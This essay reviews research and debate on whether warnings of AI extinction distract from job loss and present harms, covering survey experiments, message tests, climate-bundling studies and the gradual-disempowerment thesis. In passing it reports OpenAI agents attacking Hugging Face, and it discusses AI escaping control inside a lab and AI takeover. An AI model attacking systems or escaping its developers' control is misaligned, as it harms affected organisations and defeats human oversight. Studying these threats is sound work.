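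Their argument is better than Bender and Hanna's in one respect, because it would still hold if we learned that AI might cause extinction. But it applies to fewer people, since anyone can fear extinction for the sake of people already alive. The advocate with 100 hours to divide counted extinction as only 12 times as bad as severe job loss, while AlgorithmWatch's criticism applies to people who would put the ratio in the thousands or higher.

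### The quarrel on the left

The argument intensified in September 2026, after the OpenAI incident and public warnings by two Anthropic researchers. Left-wing campaigners against data centers complained that predictions of runaway AI drew political attention away from water use, emissions and the poor conditions of data workers in the Global South. Phillips (2026) answered them in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, published in the socialist magazine Jacobin. He grants that Silicon Valley overpromised on cryptocurrency and the Metaverse, and that predictions of doom have failed before. But he argues that the danger can still be real after false alarms, as it was in the story of the boy who cried wolf.

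Phillips points out that many people who call for precautions do not profit from AI. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, has warned of risks to the banking system, and the UK government's AI Security Institute has turned to cyberattacks and catastrophic risks. These examples weaken the claim that the alarm is only marketing. They do less to support fears of extinction, since a banking crisis would not wipe out humanity. Phillips says readers can accept his case without finding extinction especially plausible.

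In his Jacobin article *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic does not dismiss the danger of superintelligence but thinks that people fixated on it are forgetting the harm AI does now. His best example is an American military analyst who used a chatbot to write a report on a Chinese ship in the spring of 2026. The chatbot invented a cargo of nuclear weapons parts, and US forces had planes in the air before officials noticed the error and called off the operation to board the ship. Marcetic offers this as a present harm, but a war between two nuclear powers could also kill a large part of humanity. A rule against using unchecked AI output in military targeting would serve people on both sides of this argument.

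Other writers on the left think that the hype critics have chosen the wrong target. *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us* argues that ending the hype would solve hardly any problems, because the political projects behind AI would remain. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *The left is missing out on AI*, complains that the left has decided to hate, mock and ignore AI at once, and has ceded the debate about its future to the right. This matters in practice for workers, because a movement that is sure AI cannot do their jobs will not have a plan ready if AI can.

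### What happens when people read about extinction

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of extinction make people care less about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people:

- Study 1, on February 1, 2024, had 3,000 participants in the United States.
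- Study 2, on May 21, had 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom.
- Study 3, on June 13, had 4,800 in the United States.

Nobody took part in more than one study. The researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to answer surveys, and balanced the samples by gender and political ideology. They assigned participants to four groups. One read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read about its immediate dangers, a third read about its benefits, and the control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite all the texts from real news items in the style of The New York Times, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

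Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. For each outcome, they judged how capable AI was of causing it, how likely it was to happen within ten years, and how large its impact would be if it did. The table gives the effects of reading headlines about existential risk. If the headlines distracted people from immediate risks, the figures for those risks should be negative.

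| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change in rating | Corrected P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
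| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low P value means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large, and researchers usually treat anything below 0.05 as a real effect. The corrected values account for the 69 hypotheses tested across the three studies.

Only one result supports the distraction argument. In Study 2, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction. Perhaps a biased hiring program seems less serious to someone who has just read about human extinction. The larger Study 3 found no such drop. It differed from Study 2 in that it had no British participants and people rated every statement instead of one from each category. But a rough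 calculation from the published results suggests that Study 3 rules out a drop of more than about 0.2 points on any of its three ten-point measures of immediate harm.

Hoes and Gilardi name job loss, alongside bias, misinformation and ethical problems, as one of the immediate harms that respondents found most pressing, even after reading about extinction. However, the article's main results combine the immediate harms, so they do not show whether reading about extinction changed how people felt about losing their jobs in particular.

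In the University of Zurich press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi said that respondents worried much more about present risks than about future catastrophes. The ratings are less clear. Respondents thought immediate harms were more likely, and thought AI more capable of causing them, but they rated the impact of existential and immediate risks about equally, which is strange if they were seriously imagining everyone's death. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a reply from someone worried about extinction, notes that people can think a danger less likely without being less concerned about it. It also offers a natural guess about why the experiments came out as they did: learning a new reason to fear AI seldom makes the other reasons look weaker.

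The experiments test a small part of the distraction argument. Participants read a few headlines in one sitting, while the public has heard about killer AI for years. Participants could also rate every risk nine out of ten, whereas a Senate committee has limited time to divide among bills. The first two studies did force a choice by asking people to rank risks, but the article's test of distraction relies on the separate ratings. The participants were also members of the public, who do not set the agenda of a legislature, newspaper or foundation. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI as humanlike, likewise counts the result against distraction in individual minds but treats agenda-setting, funding and regulatory attention as open questions.

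### Companies and lawmakers

Swoboda and colleagues examined each of the four supposed effects and rejected most of them. One member of the team, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so readers may want to check their reasoning carefully.

They accept that investment soared. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear. They are probably right about 2023, though Seymour's point about the founding of OpenAI suggests that fear of AI brought money into the field earlier. Even so, money for building AI does not have to be taken from efforts to make it fair or to protect workers.

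The claim about executives has the best support, at least as a description. Company leaders are prominent in AI policy, and in 2023 they offered the White House voluntary commitments. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that talk of extinction made them prominent, since tobacco and energy companies gained great influence over policy by playing down dangers. Not all AI executives still ask to regulate themselves, and Amodei now wants the government to be able to block his company's models.

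There is less evidence that companies use future risks to draw attention away from present harms. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, its chief executive called them unacceptable and the company took the feature offline. The same year, whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety. A company that wanted the public to talk about extinction would have had no reason to silence its employees.

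The claim about legislation has the weakest support. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, partly because it overlooked dangers from smaller models. In Britain, a House of Lords committee called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. Bender and Hanna's story about Schumer is striking, but it concerns a question he asked at the eighth of nine forums and is little evidence of what happened at the others.

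These examples are mostly from 2023 and 2024, and legislators have since paid more attention to future risks. California has passed SB 53, and a bill in Congress would ban superintelligence. Bills on AI and jobs have also multiplied. Wyden introduced his unemployment bill in October 2026, weeks after the loudest warnings about extinction so far. One sequence of events cannot prove that neither issue harms the other, but it is not what we would expect if the distraction argument were right.

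The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan once believed the distraction argument but has publicly changed his mind. In a comment that *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* reproduces, he says he thinks the evidence contradicts both the claim that talk of extinction distracts individuals and the claim that it distracts groups that lobby for laws. Since the Biden order, he says, AI ethics and AI safety campaigners have repeatedly benefited from each other's efforts, even though they mostly refuse to work together.

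### Newsrooms and funders

Showing that stories about extinction crowd out stories about layoffs or wrongful arrests requires evidence of what the extinction stories replaced, which could have been a report on facial recognition or a piece about a new phone. Hoes and Gilardi cite research on British headlines to support their statement that alarmist coverage of AI often takes up existential themes, but this does not show what that coverage replaced. Swoboda and colleagues rely on a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, which found that Google searches related to AI ethics had grown or held steady while concern about extinction rose. Searches measure what readers are curious about, which may differ from what editors choose to publish.

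A period with less talk of extinction might provide a better test. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, March 2026) described a public that had moved on from extinction after 2023 and started using AI for tasks such as planning birthday parties. If that impression is accurate, a researcher could compare coverage of AI's present harms in the months of 2023 when extinction was widely discussed, the quieter period that followed, and the autumn of 2026. If talk of extinction distracts from present harms, those harms should get more coverage in the quieter period.

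The critics' most concrete evidence concerns money. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on preventing misaligned AI. They add that one of its fellowships placed a staff member with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and that Schumer later chose Heinrich as one of four senators to lead the Senate's work on AI. This is good evidence that people worried about extinction have money and access, but it does not show that anyone else lost either. Researchers on bias and employment lost funding only if Open Philanthropy would otherwise have given them some of the $336 million, rather than spending it all on something else, such as malaria. Grunewald found that AI ethics organizations continued to receive funding, but that does not show how much they would have received if nobody feared extinction.

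Access to advisers may matter more than money, because an adviser's time is harder to expand than a foundation's budget. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs between present and future risks exist. For example, removing biased material from training data may help people whom AI treats unfairly today but do nothing to prevent an AI takeover. So the second premise, that the four effects would amount to distraction, is not true in general but could still be true of a particular office or budget.

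### How much attention extinction deserves

Even if talk of extinction did take attention from present harms, its defenders could answer that the risk deserved the attention. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) makes this case against Nature's editors, who had told readers in their editorial to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday. He argues that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing seven people, after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. For a technology that might kill everyone, Price suggests a crude upper limit on acceptable risk of about one in ten million, roughly the rate of serious accidents on commercial flights. By that standard, Nature's editors would have needed extraordinary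 confidence to dismiss the risk, and he doubts that they had the expertise to justify it.

An obvious objection to this rule is that it could forbid almost anything, since anyone can invent a tiny chance of a huge disaster. Price replies that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny. AlgorithmWatch would not accept that reply, because those probabilities are personal judgments about something that has never happened, unlike the accident rate for aircraft. Price answers that people who manage risks often have to work with rough estimates, and that doing nothing is also a choice.

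Price argues persuasively that nobody should ignore extinction, and he wants people to work on present harms too. But his rule only determines when a risk is worth attention, so a critic can accept it and still think extinction gets too much. Someone who has just lost a job to software might reasonably ask why a senator's office has an adviser on superintelligence but nobody who can explain how to claim benefits.

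## The claim that a jobs agenda pushes extinction risk aside

Some people who fear extinction expect that once AI visibly puts people out of work, politicians will talk about little else and delay laws to reduce extinction risk. Anton Leicht's *AI Policy & Labor Politics* (2025) gives the fullest version of this argument. Leicht is a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and writes a newsletter about the politics of AI. His critics reply that extinction risk now gets so little public attention that it has little to lose.

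### Why job loss could take over AI policy

Leicht wrote in February 2025, shortly after OpenAI released Operator and Deep Research, two early AI agents that could do some office tasks by themselves. He gave three reasons why job loss tends to swallow any issue it becomes part of:

- Voters can see it. Unemployment figures are always in the news, and people know when a friend has lost a job. A factory closure mostly hurts one town, but AI could affect so many occupations that most people would know somebody it had replaced.
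- It decides votes. People vote partly on how safe their jobs feel and how they expect the economy to do.
- Politicians know how to campaign on it. Most large parties have promised jobs for generations and have policies ready. They could negotiate job guarantees with employers, slow the use of AI with oversight rules, or ban it from certain tasks. They could also simply stop helping the industry with quick permits and new power supplies.

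Extinction risk has none of these advantages, since nobody can watch it rise from month to month. Leicht predicted that reporters at every political press conference on AI would soon ask about jobs before asking about China or safety. He saw an early sign at the White House launch of Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build AI infrastructure, where executives promised huge advances in science but reporters kept asking about unemployment.

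The claim about ready-made policies is the weakest of the three. In June 2025 Leicht himself wrote that political support was mounting for a policy platform that did not yet exist. He explained part of the difficulty in an interview for ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis* (2026). Wage insurance or early retirement can tide over a 55-year-old steelworker, but neither helps a 22-year-old graduate who cannot get a first office job. His own tentative answer, subsidizing the hiring of junior staff, is not a long-standing campaign promise.

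Recent polling fits his point about visibility. According to The Argument, an online magazine that runs its own polls, American voters oppose a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where AI has already had the most effect. If opinion follows visible harm, pressure to protect jobs could grow quickly once layoffs spread.

### Three strategies for safety advocates

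Leicht thought that this shift would force people who campaign on AI safety to choose among three strategies.

Safety advocates could side with the workers whose jobs AI threatens. Both groups might want AI to develop more slowly, and the workers would bring votes. Supporters of California's safety bill SB 1047 had already sought help from the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. But advocates who join a campaign against automation will find it much harder to persuade officials who want rapid progress, such as David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI.

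Safety advocates could instead side with the companies and officials who are pushing the technology forward, since many advocates believe that advanced AI would bring enormous benefits if people could keep it under control. If they convinced the government that safety rules were part of succeeding with AI, they might get those rules without winning over the public. But voters who later turn against AI may also blame everyone who seemed to support it.

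Safety groups could also avoid taking sides and offer technical proposals to anyone interested. Small measures might pass this way, but a major one, such as a slowdown or an international organization, needs politicians who will take political risks for it. Few will do so for a proposal that helps neither side in the argument they care about. The strategy also depends on every group keeping to it, since one that allies itself with a party can make all the others look partisan.

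Leicht did not recommend any of the three, but he noted that labor politics could also divide the people who want AI to advance as fast as possible. Donald Trump had promised voters jobs, while some of the technology executives around him expected so much disruption that they favored a basic income. The two sides had already quarreled in December 2024 over visas for skilled foreign workers. A jobs agenda that breaks up the alliance behind rapid AI development could therefore help people who fear extinction, even if it never mentions extinction.

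### The case against a mass movement

In September 2025 Leicht went further in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, arguing that a popular movement against extinction risk would probably do more harm than good. At the time, the protest group PauseAI was growing, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares were about to publish a book about AI takeover for the general public.

He expected other causes to take over the protest movement. He thought arguments about losing control of AI were too complicated to draw large crowds, so organizers would have to recruit people who dislike AI for other reasons, such as fear for their jobs, environmental damage or distrust of big technology companies. Those people would want results on the issues that made them join.

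The organizers would struggle to keep their original purpose because, in Leicht's view, nobody yet knows which safety laws will work. A movement founded to stop AI at the level of GPT-4 would already have had to find a new demand, and supporters often see that as a betrayal. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths, but leaders of an AI safety movement could not easily show that a change of plan was working, since reductions in extinction risk can't be counted. Leicht also pointed to the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different motives behind one demand and could not transfer them to another. That example is less convincing now, since Nigel Farage has gathered many of the same voters behind a new party, Reform UK.

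His other objection concerned credibility. Ninety-nine senators voted in 2025 against a proposal to stop states from passing their own AI laws. Leicht thought they did so because they believed the public opposition was genuine. If wealthy donors had organized that opposition, critics could have dismissed it as fake. Experts who advise governments could lose credibility too, because politicians would associate them with the movement's most extreme members.

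Safety groups have had trouble of this kind. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) recounts how the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, hired John Sherman to lead its public outreach and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the wording. In April 2026 police arrested a man over a firebomb attack on Sam Altman's house. The man had reportedly posted in PauseAI's online forum. PauseAI condemned the attack, but its critics could embarrass it without proving that it was responsible.

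Leicht preferred small groups that speak honestly for one part of the public. He named labor as a suitable subject, along with artists and copyright, so he was not telling safety advocates to ignore jobs. His model was Encode, a youth organization that made progress by campaigning against sexual abuse images of children. A group of office workers who wanted limits on AI would fit that model if it really represented office workers.

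### Whether job loss is a second cause

*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* (2026) begins with an imaginary asteroid that is as likely as not to strike Earth in 2035. The astronomer who found it warns Congress and sets up an institute to deflect it, but she also keeps posting about zoning reform. She may be right about zoning, but people will start to wonder how serious the asteroid threat is if she has so much attention left for something else.

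The essay divides politics into two kinds. "Load-bearing" politics is whatever safety advocates cannot avoid, such as control of computing power, licenses for AI models, and treaties. Everything else is "hobby politics", and every opinion advocates express on it reduces the whole movement's credibility with people who do not already agree. The examples of hobby politics are immigration, feminism, the Middle East and housing in San Francisco. The essay does not list job loss in either group, so it is not direct evidence against a jobs agenda.

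Job loss from AI is much more closely connected to extinction risk than zoning is to the asteroid. Suppose fragments of the asteroid will hit coastal towns a few years before the main body arrives. Nobody would doubt the astronomer's sincerity because she also wanted to evacuate the towns, and the first impacts might well persuade people who had ignored her. Similarly, a safety advocate who predicts layoffs is still talking about what powerful AI will do. The essay also counts preventing humanity's complete disempowerment among the movement's central aims, so anyone who thinks mass job loss leads to disempowerment would have to treat job loss as a central concern too.

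The remedies for job loss are harder to include in a campaign against extinction risk. Longer unemployment benefits would not keep AI under control. A conservative who would vote for compulsory testing of AI models might stop listening if the same campaigner also asked for higher taxes and a universal basic income. So it seems fair to treat job loss itself as part of the campaign against extinction risk, but many of the proposed responses to it as a separate cause.

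For someone who thinks job loss matters for its own sake, the essay is mainly advice about how to organize. It recommends that safety organizations take no position on other issues, and that people in public roles keep their other causes private. A person could follow this advice and still support wage insurance through a different group. One commenter objected that Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, posts about climate change and dozens of other subjects without anyone doubting that he cares about the climate. The commenter added that people who fight for decades to save the world should also spend some time making it worth living in. The author replied that each unrelated opinion still drives away potential supporters and gains nothing in return.

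This reply rests on a view of how climate change became a partisan issue. The essay argues that fossil fuel companies spent decades presenting climate policy as a left-wing project, and that activists helped them by taking up every other left-wing cause. Persuadable Republicans then concluded that supporting climate policy meant accepting a package they disliked. There may still be time to prevent this with AI. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and observed that AI has not become strongly polarizing, even though people widely expect it to transform work.

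### The reply that extinction needs allies

Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reported the opposing view in April 2026. It described a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office the month before, which drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Several campaigners said the cause was too small to turn allies away, and the article cited a 2025 Seismic Foundation poll in which existential risk ranked last among the public's concerns about AI.

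Alex McCoy, who organizes on the left for the political advocacy group Humans First, expects Congress to pass some kind of AI law and says the organized groups that turn up will decide what is in it. He argues that safety advocates can never match the industry's money, so they need the support of people who have other reasons to want limits. McCoy describes job loss, surveillance and harm to children as symptoms of one disease, the enormous power of a few investors and executives who answer to nobody. In his view, people who worry about these harms can also take extinction risk seriously: "It doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet."

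Sherman, who now runs two organizations that warn the public about AI, says that extinction is his main concern but that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination." He imagines an Ohio family in which the father is uneasy about AI at his office, a company is building a data center behind the local school, and a daughter wants to leave college for a construction job. Sherman would start with whichever of these worries the family already has. Akshyae Singh, who trains people to make videos about AI safety, thinks most people can follow the argument about catastrophe if someone explains it in ordinary language. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* proposes a coalition against concentrated power, which advocates would build by going to unions, churches and town halls.

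In the same article, Leicht objects that an "omnicause", a campaign about everything, will drop extinction risk when the time comes to write a law. McCoy and Sherman answer that extinction risk was never going to be in the bill, so nobody can push it out. That answer was stronger in April than it is now, because several heads of AI companies have since called for a slower pace and Congress has received a bill to ban superintelligence. Safety advocates now have proposals that a coalition partner could trade away.

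A reader commenting below the article feared that a coalition built from left-wing causes would lose the right, though he thought conservatives could be won over by arguments framed in their own terms. He wrote that populist Republicans would be horrified by a future in which people live permanently on a basic income and can't improve their lives through hard work. If he is right, concern about job loss could bring conservatives into the coalition, but a promise of income support could drive them out.

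### Regulating AI and preventing extinction are different goals

Leicht and his critics are partly arguing about different outcomes. A jobs campaign might increase support for regulating AI in general or for measures that would make extinction less likely, and it would be easy to mistake the first kind of support for the second.

Support for AI regulation in general is already high. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a poll in which 89% of British people wanted an independent AI regulator with real powers, and an October 2025 Gallup poll in which 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. A law on data security would satisfy many of those people without affecting superintelligence.

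In his ChinaTalk interview, Leicht used the example of 10% unemployment. He thinks voters would then demand a pause on deployment, meaning the use of AI by businesses and the public. They would be angry that AI was suddenly everywhere, and much less interested in how fast the next model was improving. A government could satisfy them by keeping AI agents out of offices while companies went on training more capable models for internal use. This would give office workers some protection but do little for people who fear extinction, since a system can escape control inside the company that built it. Leicht therefore doubts that a coalition for a pause would hold together once its members had to specify what they wanted to pause.

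Efforts to protect jobs can also reduce extinction risk by accident. Opponents of data centers often care about electricity bills or jobs, but fewer data centers would mean less computing power for training new models. Leicht accepts that a broad populist coalition could form around limits on construction. He worries that developers would build elsewhere and the risk would continue there.

### Tests of what persuades people

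The Seismic Foundation, which campaigns to raise public concern about AI, tried to find out which messages would move people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything highly. A message scores above zero if people pick it as most compelling more often than as least compelling.

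| Theme | Result |
|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest average score |
| Children | Second, with the most consistent scores across its three messages |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest |
| Inequality | More often picked as least compelling |
| Mental health | More often picked as least compelling, largely because of one unpopular message |
| Existential risk | Lowest average score |

Extinction ranked last or second to last of the six themes for most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

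Two of the paper's four contributors work for Seismic, another works for a campaign agency, and the fourth works for a think tank. They want the public to demand stricter AI rules, which is a reason to check their interpretation, but they would have had little motive to make extinction look like a weak message because they take the risk seriously. A bigger limitation is that the test compared messages and did not count petitions signed or calls to legislators. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own job with politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

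People can be concerned about extinction despite its low score. Trippenbach and colleagues report that about 60% of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI. In Seismic's June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. So people may be roughly as concerned about loss of control as about work, but find it a less compelling reason to act. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and have no personal experience to compare with an AI takeover. They acknowledge that they have not tested these explanations for AI.

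The same survey gives the coalition's supporters another argument. When Seismic asked people to rank the world's problems, AI came below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. If a jobs campaign attracted people who were not thinking about AI, it could increase the attention available for every AI issue. Attention to jobs need not then reduce attention to extinction risk, although committee time in Congress would remain just as scarce.

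Trippenbach and colleagues agree with Leicht that a movement focused only on catastrophe would probably fail. They hope anger about jobs and children will lead to independent audits, safety testing before release and liability rules, which governments could later use against larger dangers. But they call this spillover "not guaranteed" and warn that a campaign could stop at something like age limits for chatbots.

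Focus groups from the summer of 2026 came closer to testing this hope. The message-testing firm Engagious had conservative and liberal men and women turn dials to show their reactions as they listened to a script. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the most effective script began with present problems, including jobs, then moved on to catastrophic risks and finally to regulation. In the first round, in July, participants supported six proposed measures whether or not they feared a catastrophe. These included government testing of AI systems, mandatory reporting of dangerous incidents, and a "kill switch" for emergencies.

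That is encouraging for the coalition, because some of these measures would help to prevent an AI takeover, and people supported them without having to believe in one. But talking about jobs did not make the catastrophe believable. The July script relied on warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. In August Engagious replaced those warnings with an account of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents, an incident most participants had never heard of. Many were horrified, and the later dangers no longer seemed like fearmongering. The groups were small, and the firm had also changed other parts of the script, but the result suggests that safety advocates gain more from describing a real incident than from using the jobs issue. The firm also did not ask about a pause, which would demand much more of voters than a kill switch.

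### What changes when people hear that automation is close

A jobs campaign also has to persuade people that their jobs are in danger, which may be harder than expected. Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced, and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University tested this in March 2024 with 2,440 American adults. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarizes the experiment. Three groups read that experts expected AI to become able to replace workers in a wide range of professions, from software engineers to nurses. One group was told this would happen in 2026, another in 2030 and the third in 2060. A control group received no date.

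Earlier dates generally did not make people more concerned about job loss. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a forecast, they found that these readers were somewhat more concerned about unemployment caused by technology than the control group was, but support for a universal basic income, retraining and limits on automation did not change. When the researchers looked at each date separately, only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about losing a job, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). They suggest people may have found it more believable than a warning of imminent disruption.

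This is a problem for anyone who hopes to win support for AI safety with forecasts of mass unemployment, since the forecasts did not even win support for helping the unemployed. It does not refute Leicht, whose argument is about layoffs that people can see. The experiment also dates from early 2024, before AI agents were in common use, and a forecast for 2026 might have sounded less far-fetched a year or two later.

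Menon and Zhang did not ask about extinction or about limits on training more capable models. In a better test of crowding out, one group would read news about job loss, a second would read news about extinction, a third would read both, and a fourth would read neither. Everyone would then divide a fixed amount of legislative time among unemployment benefits, limits on automation, safety testing and a halt to training. If the people who read both gave less time to safety testing and a halt than those who read only about extinction, that would be direct evidence for Leicht's fear.

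### Evidence from climate policy

Climate campaigners have already tried combining a distant danger with help for workers. The Green New Deal, a set of proposals from the American left, combined cuts in carbon emissions with jobs, health care and housing. *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action* (Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2020) tested this approach on 2,476 Americans in summer 2019. Each participant saw three pairs of randomly generated climate packages and chose one from each pair. The packages differed in their economic and social programs, carbon tax, cost and political sponsors, so the researchers could estimate how much each part affected people's choices.

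Adding a job guarantee to a package with no economic program made people 12 percentage points more likely to choose it. Including help for workers did not clearly turn Republicans against the package. But government health insurance and free college raised support among Democrats and lowered it among Republicans.

Marshall, Anderson and colleagues (2024) got a less hopeful result in *Neutral and negative effects of policy bundling on support for decarbonization*. In 2021, they asked 2,521 Americans to rate four climate policies, either alone or with one addition, on a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 1 (strongly support). None of the additions raised support.

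| Study | Addition to the climate policy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Bergquist and colleagues | Job guarantee | +12 percentage points |
| | Unionized clean energy jobs | +10 percentage points |
| | Retraining for fossil fuel workers | +6 percentage points |
| Marshall and colleagues | Economic redistribution | 0.00 on the 0–1 scale |
| | Roads, bridges and railways | −0.01, no significant change |
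| | Social justice measures | −0.05 on the 0–1 scale |
| | Pause on new environmental regulations | −0.08 on the 0–1 scale |

The economic redistribution result is the most relevant to income support because one of the four policies in that category was a monthly cash payment to citizens. The pause on environmental rules was meant to attract conservatives, but it drove liberals away and brought in no significant number of conservatives.

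The two studies asked different questions, which may explain much of the disagreement. Someone who slightly supports a carbon tax might rate it the same with or without a job guarantee, but still choose the package with the guarantee over the one without. A bill's sponsors need to know whether people would support it at all, and Marshall and colleagues' ratings are probably the better guide to that. On this evidence, adding income support to an AI safety bill might barely change public support, while adding a measure that one side dislikes could reduce it substantially.

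The comparison between climate policy and AI policy has limits. Retraining a coal miner makes up for a loss that climate policy itself would cause, whereas a pause on AI development would delay job losses, so voters might see less reason to put income support in the same bill. But people's dislike of paying probably does carry over to AI. In the study by Bergquist and colleagues, a climate package that raised household energy bills by $55 a month was 21 points less popular than one that raised them by $10. That effect was larger than the job guarantee's, so an AI bill could lose more support through its cost to households than it gained by helping workers.

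## The claim that economic disruption is itself a route to catastrophe

Whether job loss belongs in a campaign against extinction depends partly on what job loss leads to. Some researchers think job loss is an early stage of gradual disempowerment. They argue that people have political power largely because companies and governments need their work, and that AI could end that need.

This argument owes most to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper by six researchers.

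### Why institutions serve people now

Kulveit and colleagues think that economies and governments give people what they want, to the extent that they do, partly because people deliberately exert control by voting, striking and boycotting companies, but mostly because these institutions cannot run without people. This dependence is easy to overlook because every economy and state so far has had it.

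Farmers, drivers and baristas help supply a cup of coffee because they want wages, and the customer can buy it because somebody pays for the customer's work too. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and pay for labor has stayed at around 60% for over a century. So the people who buy most of the output are largely the people who produce it.

States have needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Governments that wanted skilled workers and motivated troops had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse an order. Culture has also depended on people, because ideas could spread only through human minds. A belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them.

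Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that governments have seized property and committed genocide. But those governments still relied on people, which limited how long they could ignore basic human needs.

### How AI could remove the need

A company that replaces staff with AI gets workers it can copy at will, without paying a minimum wage or social security contributions. Its competitors have to follow or lose business. Employers and students stop investing in skills that AI may soon have, which makes people even less able to compete with AI. As wages shrink, workers also matter less to companies as customers.

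| Institution | Why it has needed people | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Workers make the goods and spend their wages on them | Companies produce with AI and sell more to other AI-run businesses |
| State | Citizens pay taxes and staff the offices, army and police | Revenue comes from AI profits, and AI runs surveillance, weapons and administration |
| Culture | Ideas spread only through human minds | AI makes and selects much of what people read and watch |

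Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions can corrupt each other as well as correct each other. A government could tax AI companies and protect workers, but a company that profits from replacing people can lobby against the rules that would stop it, and spend its higher profits on more lobbying. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to sway politicians and public opinion. Each government also fears falling behind countries that automate faster.

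Nobody has to plan any of this. David Duvenaud, one of the six researchers, told Robert Wiblin in an interview recorded in August 2025 that humans could lose control even if every AI system faithfully followed its operator's goals.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two degrees of disempowerment. In the milder one, people live comfortably on investments or a basic income, but their choices shape less and less of the economy. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many cannot afford necessities, which could end in extinction. In a simple model in the paper, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has taken over every task, so early prosperity would not prove the theory wrong.

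### The comparison with oil states

No country has yet stopped needing workers, but some governments get much of their money from oil or minerals instead of from taxing their citizens' work. These countries, which political scientists call rentier states, often do worse than others at raising ordinary people's living standards, a pattern known as the resource curse. Drago and Laine predict in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that AI will have a similar effect.

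They argue that governments and companies invest in ordinary people because people produce taxes or profits, and because they can threaten their rulers' hold on power by voting or revolting. Oil weakens the first reason, since better schools do not bring in more oil money. AI could weaken both, because it could replace workers and also staff the security forces that put down revolts. A government living on AI revenue would also have less reason to develop other industries than Saudi Arabia has, since oil eventually runs out.

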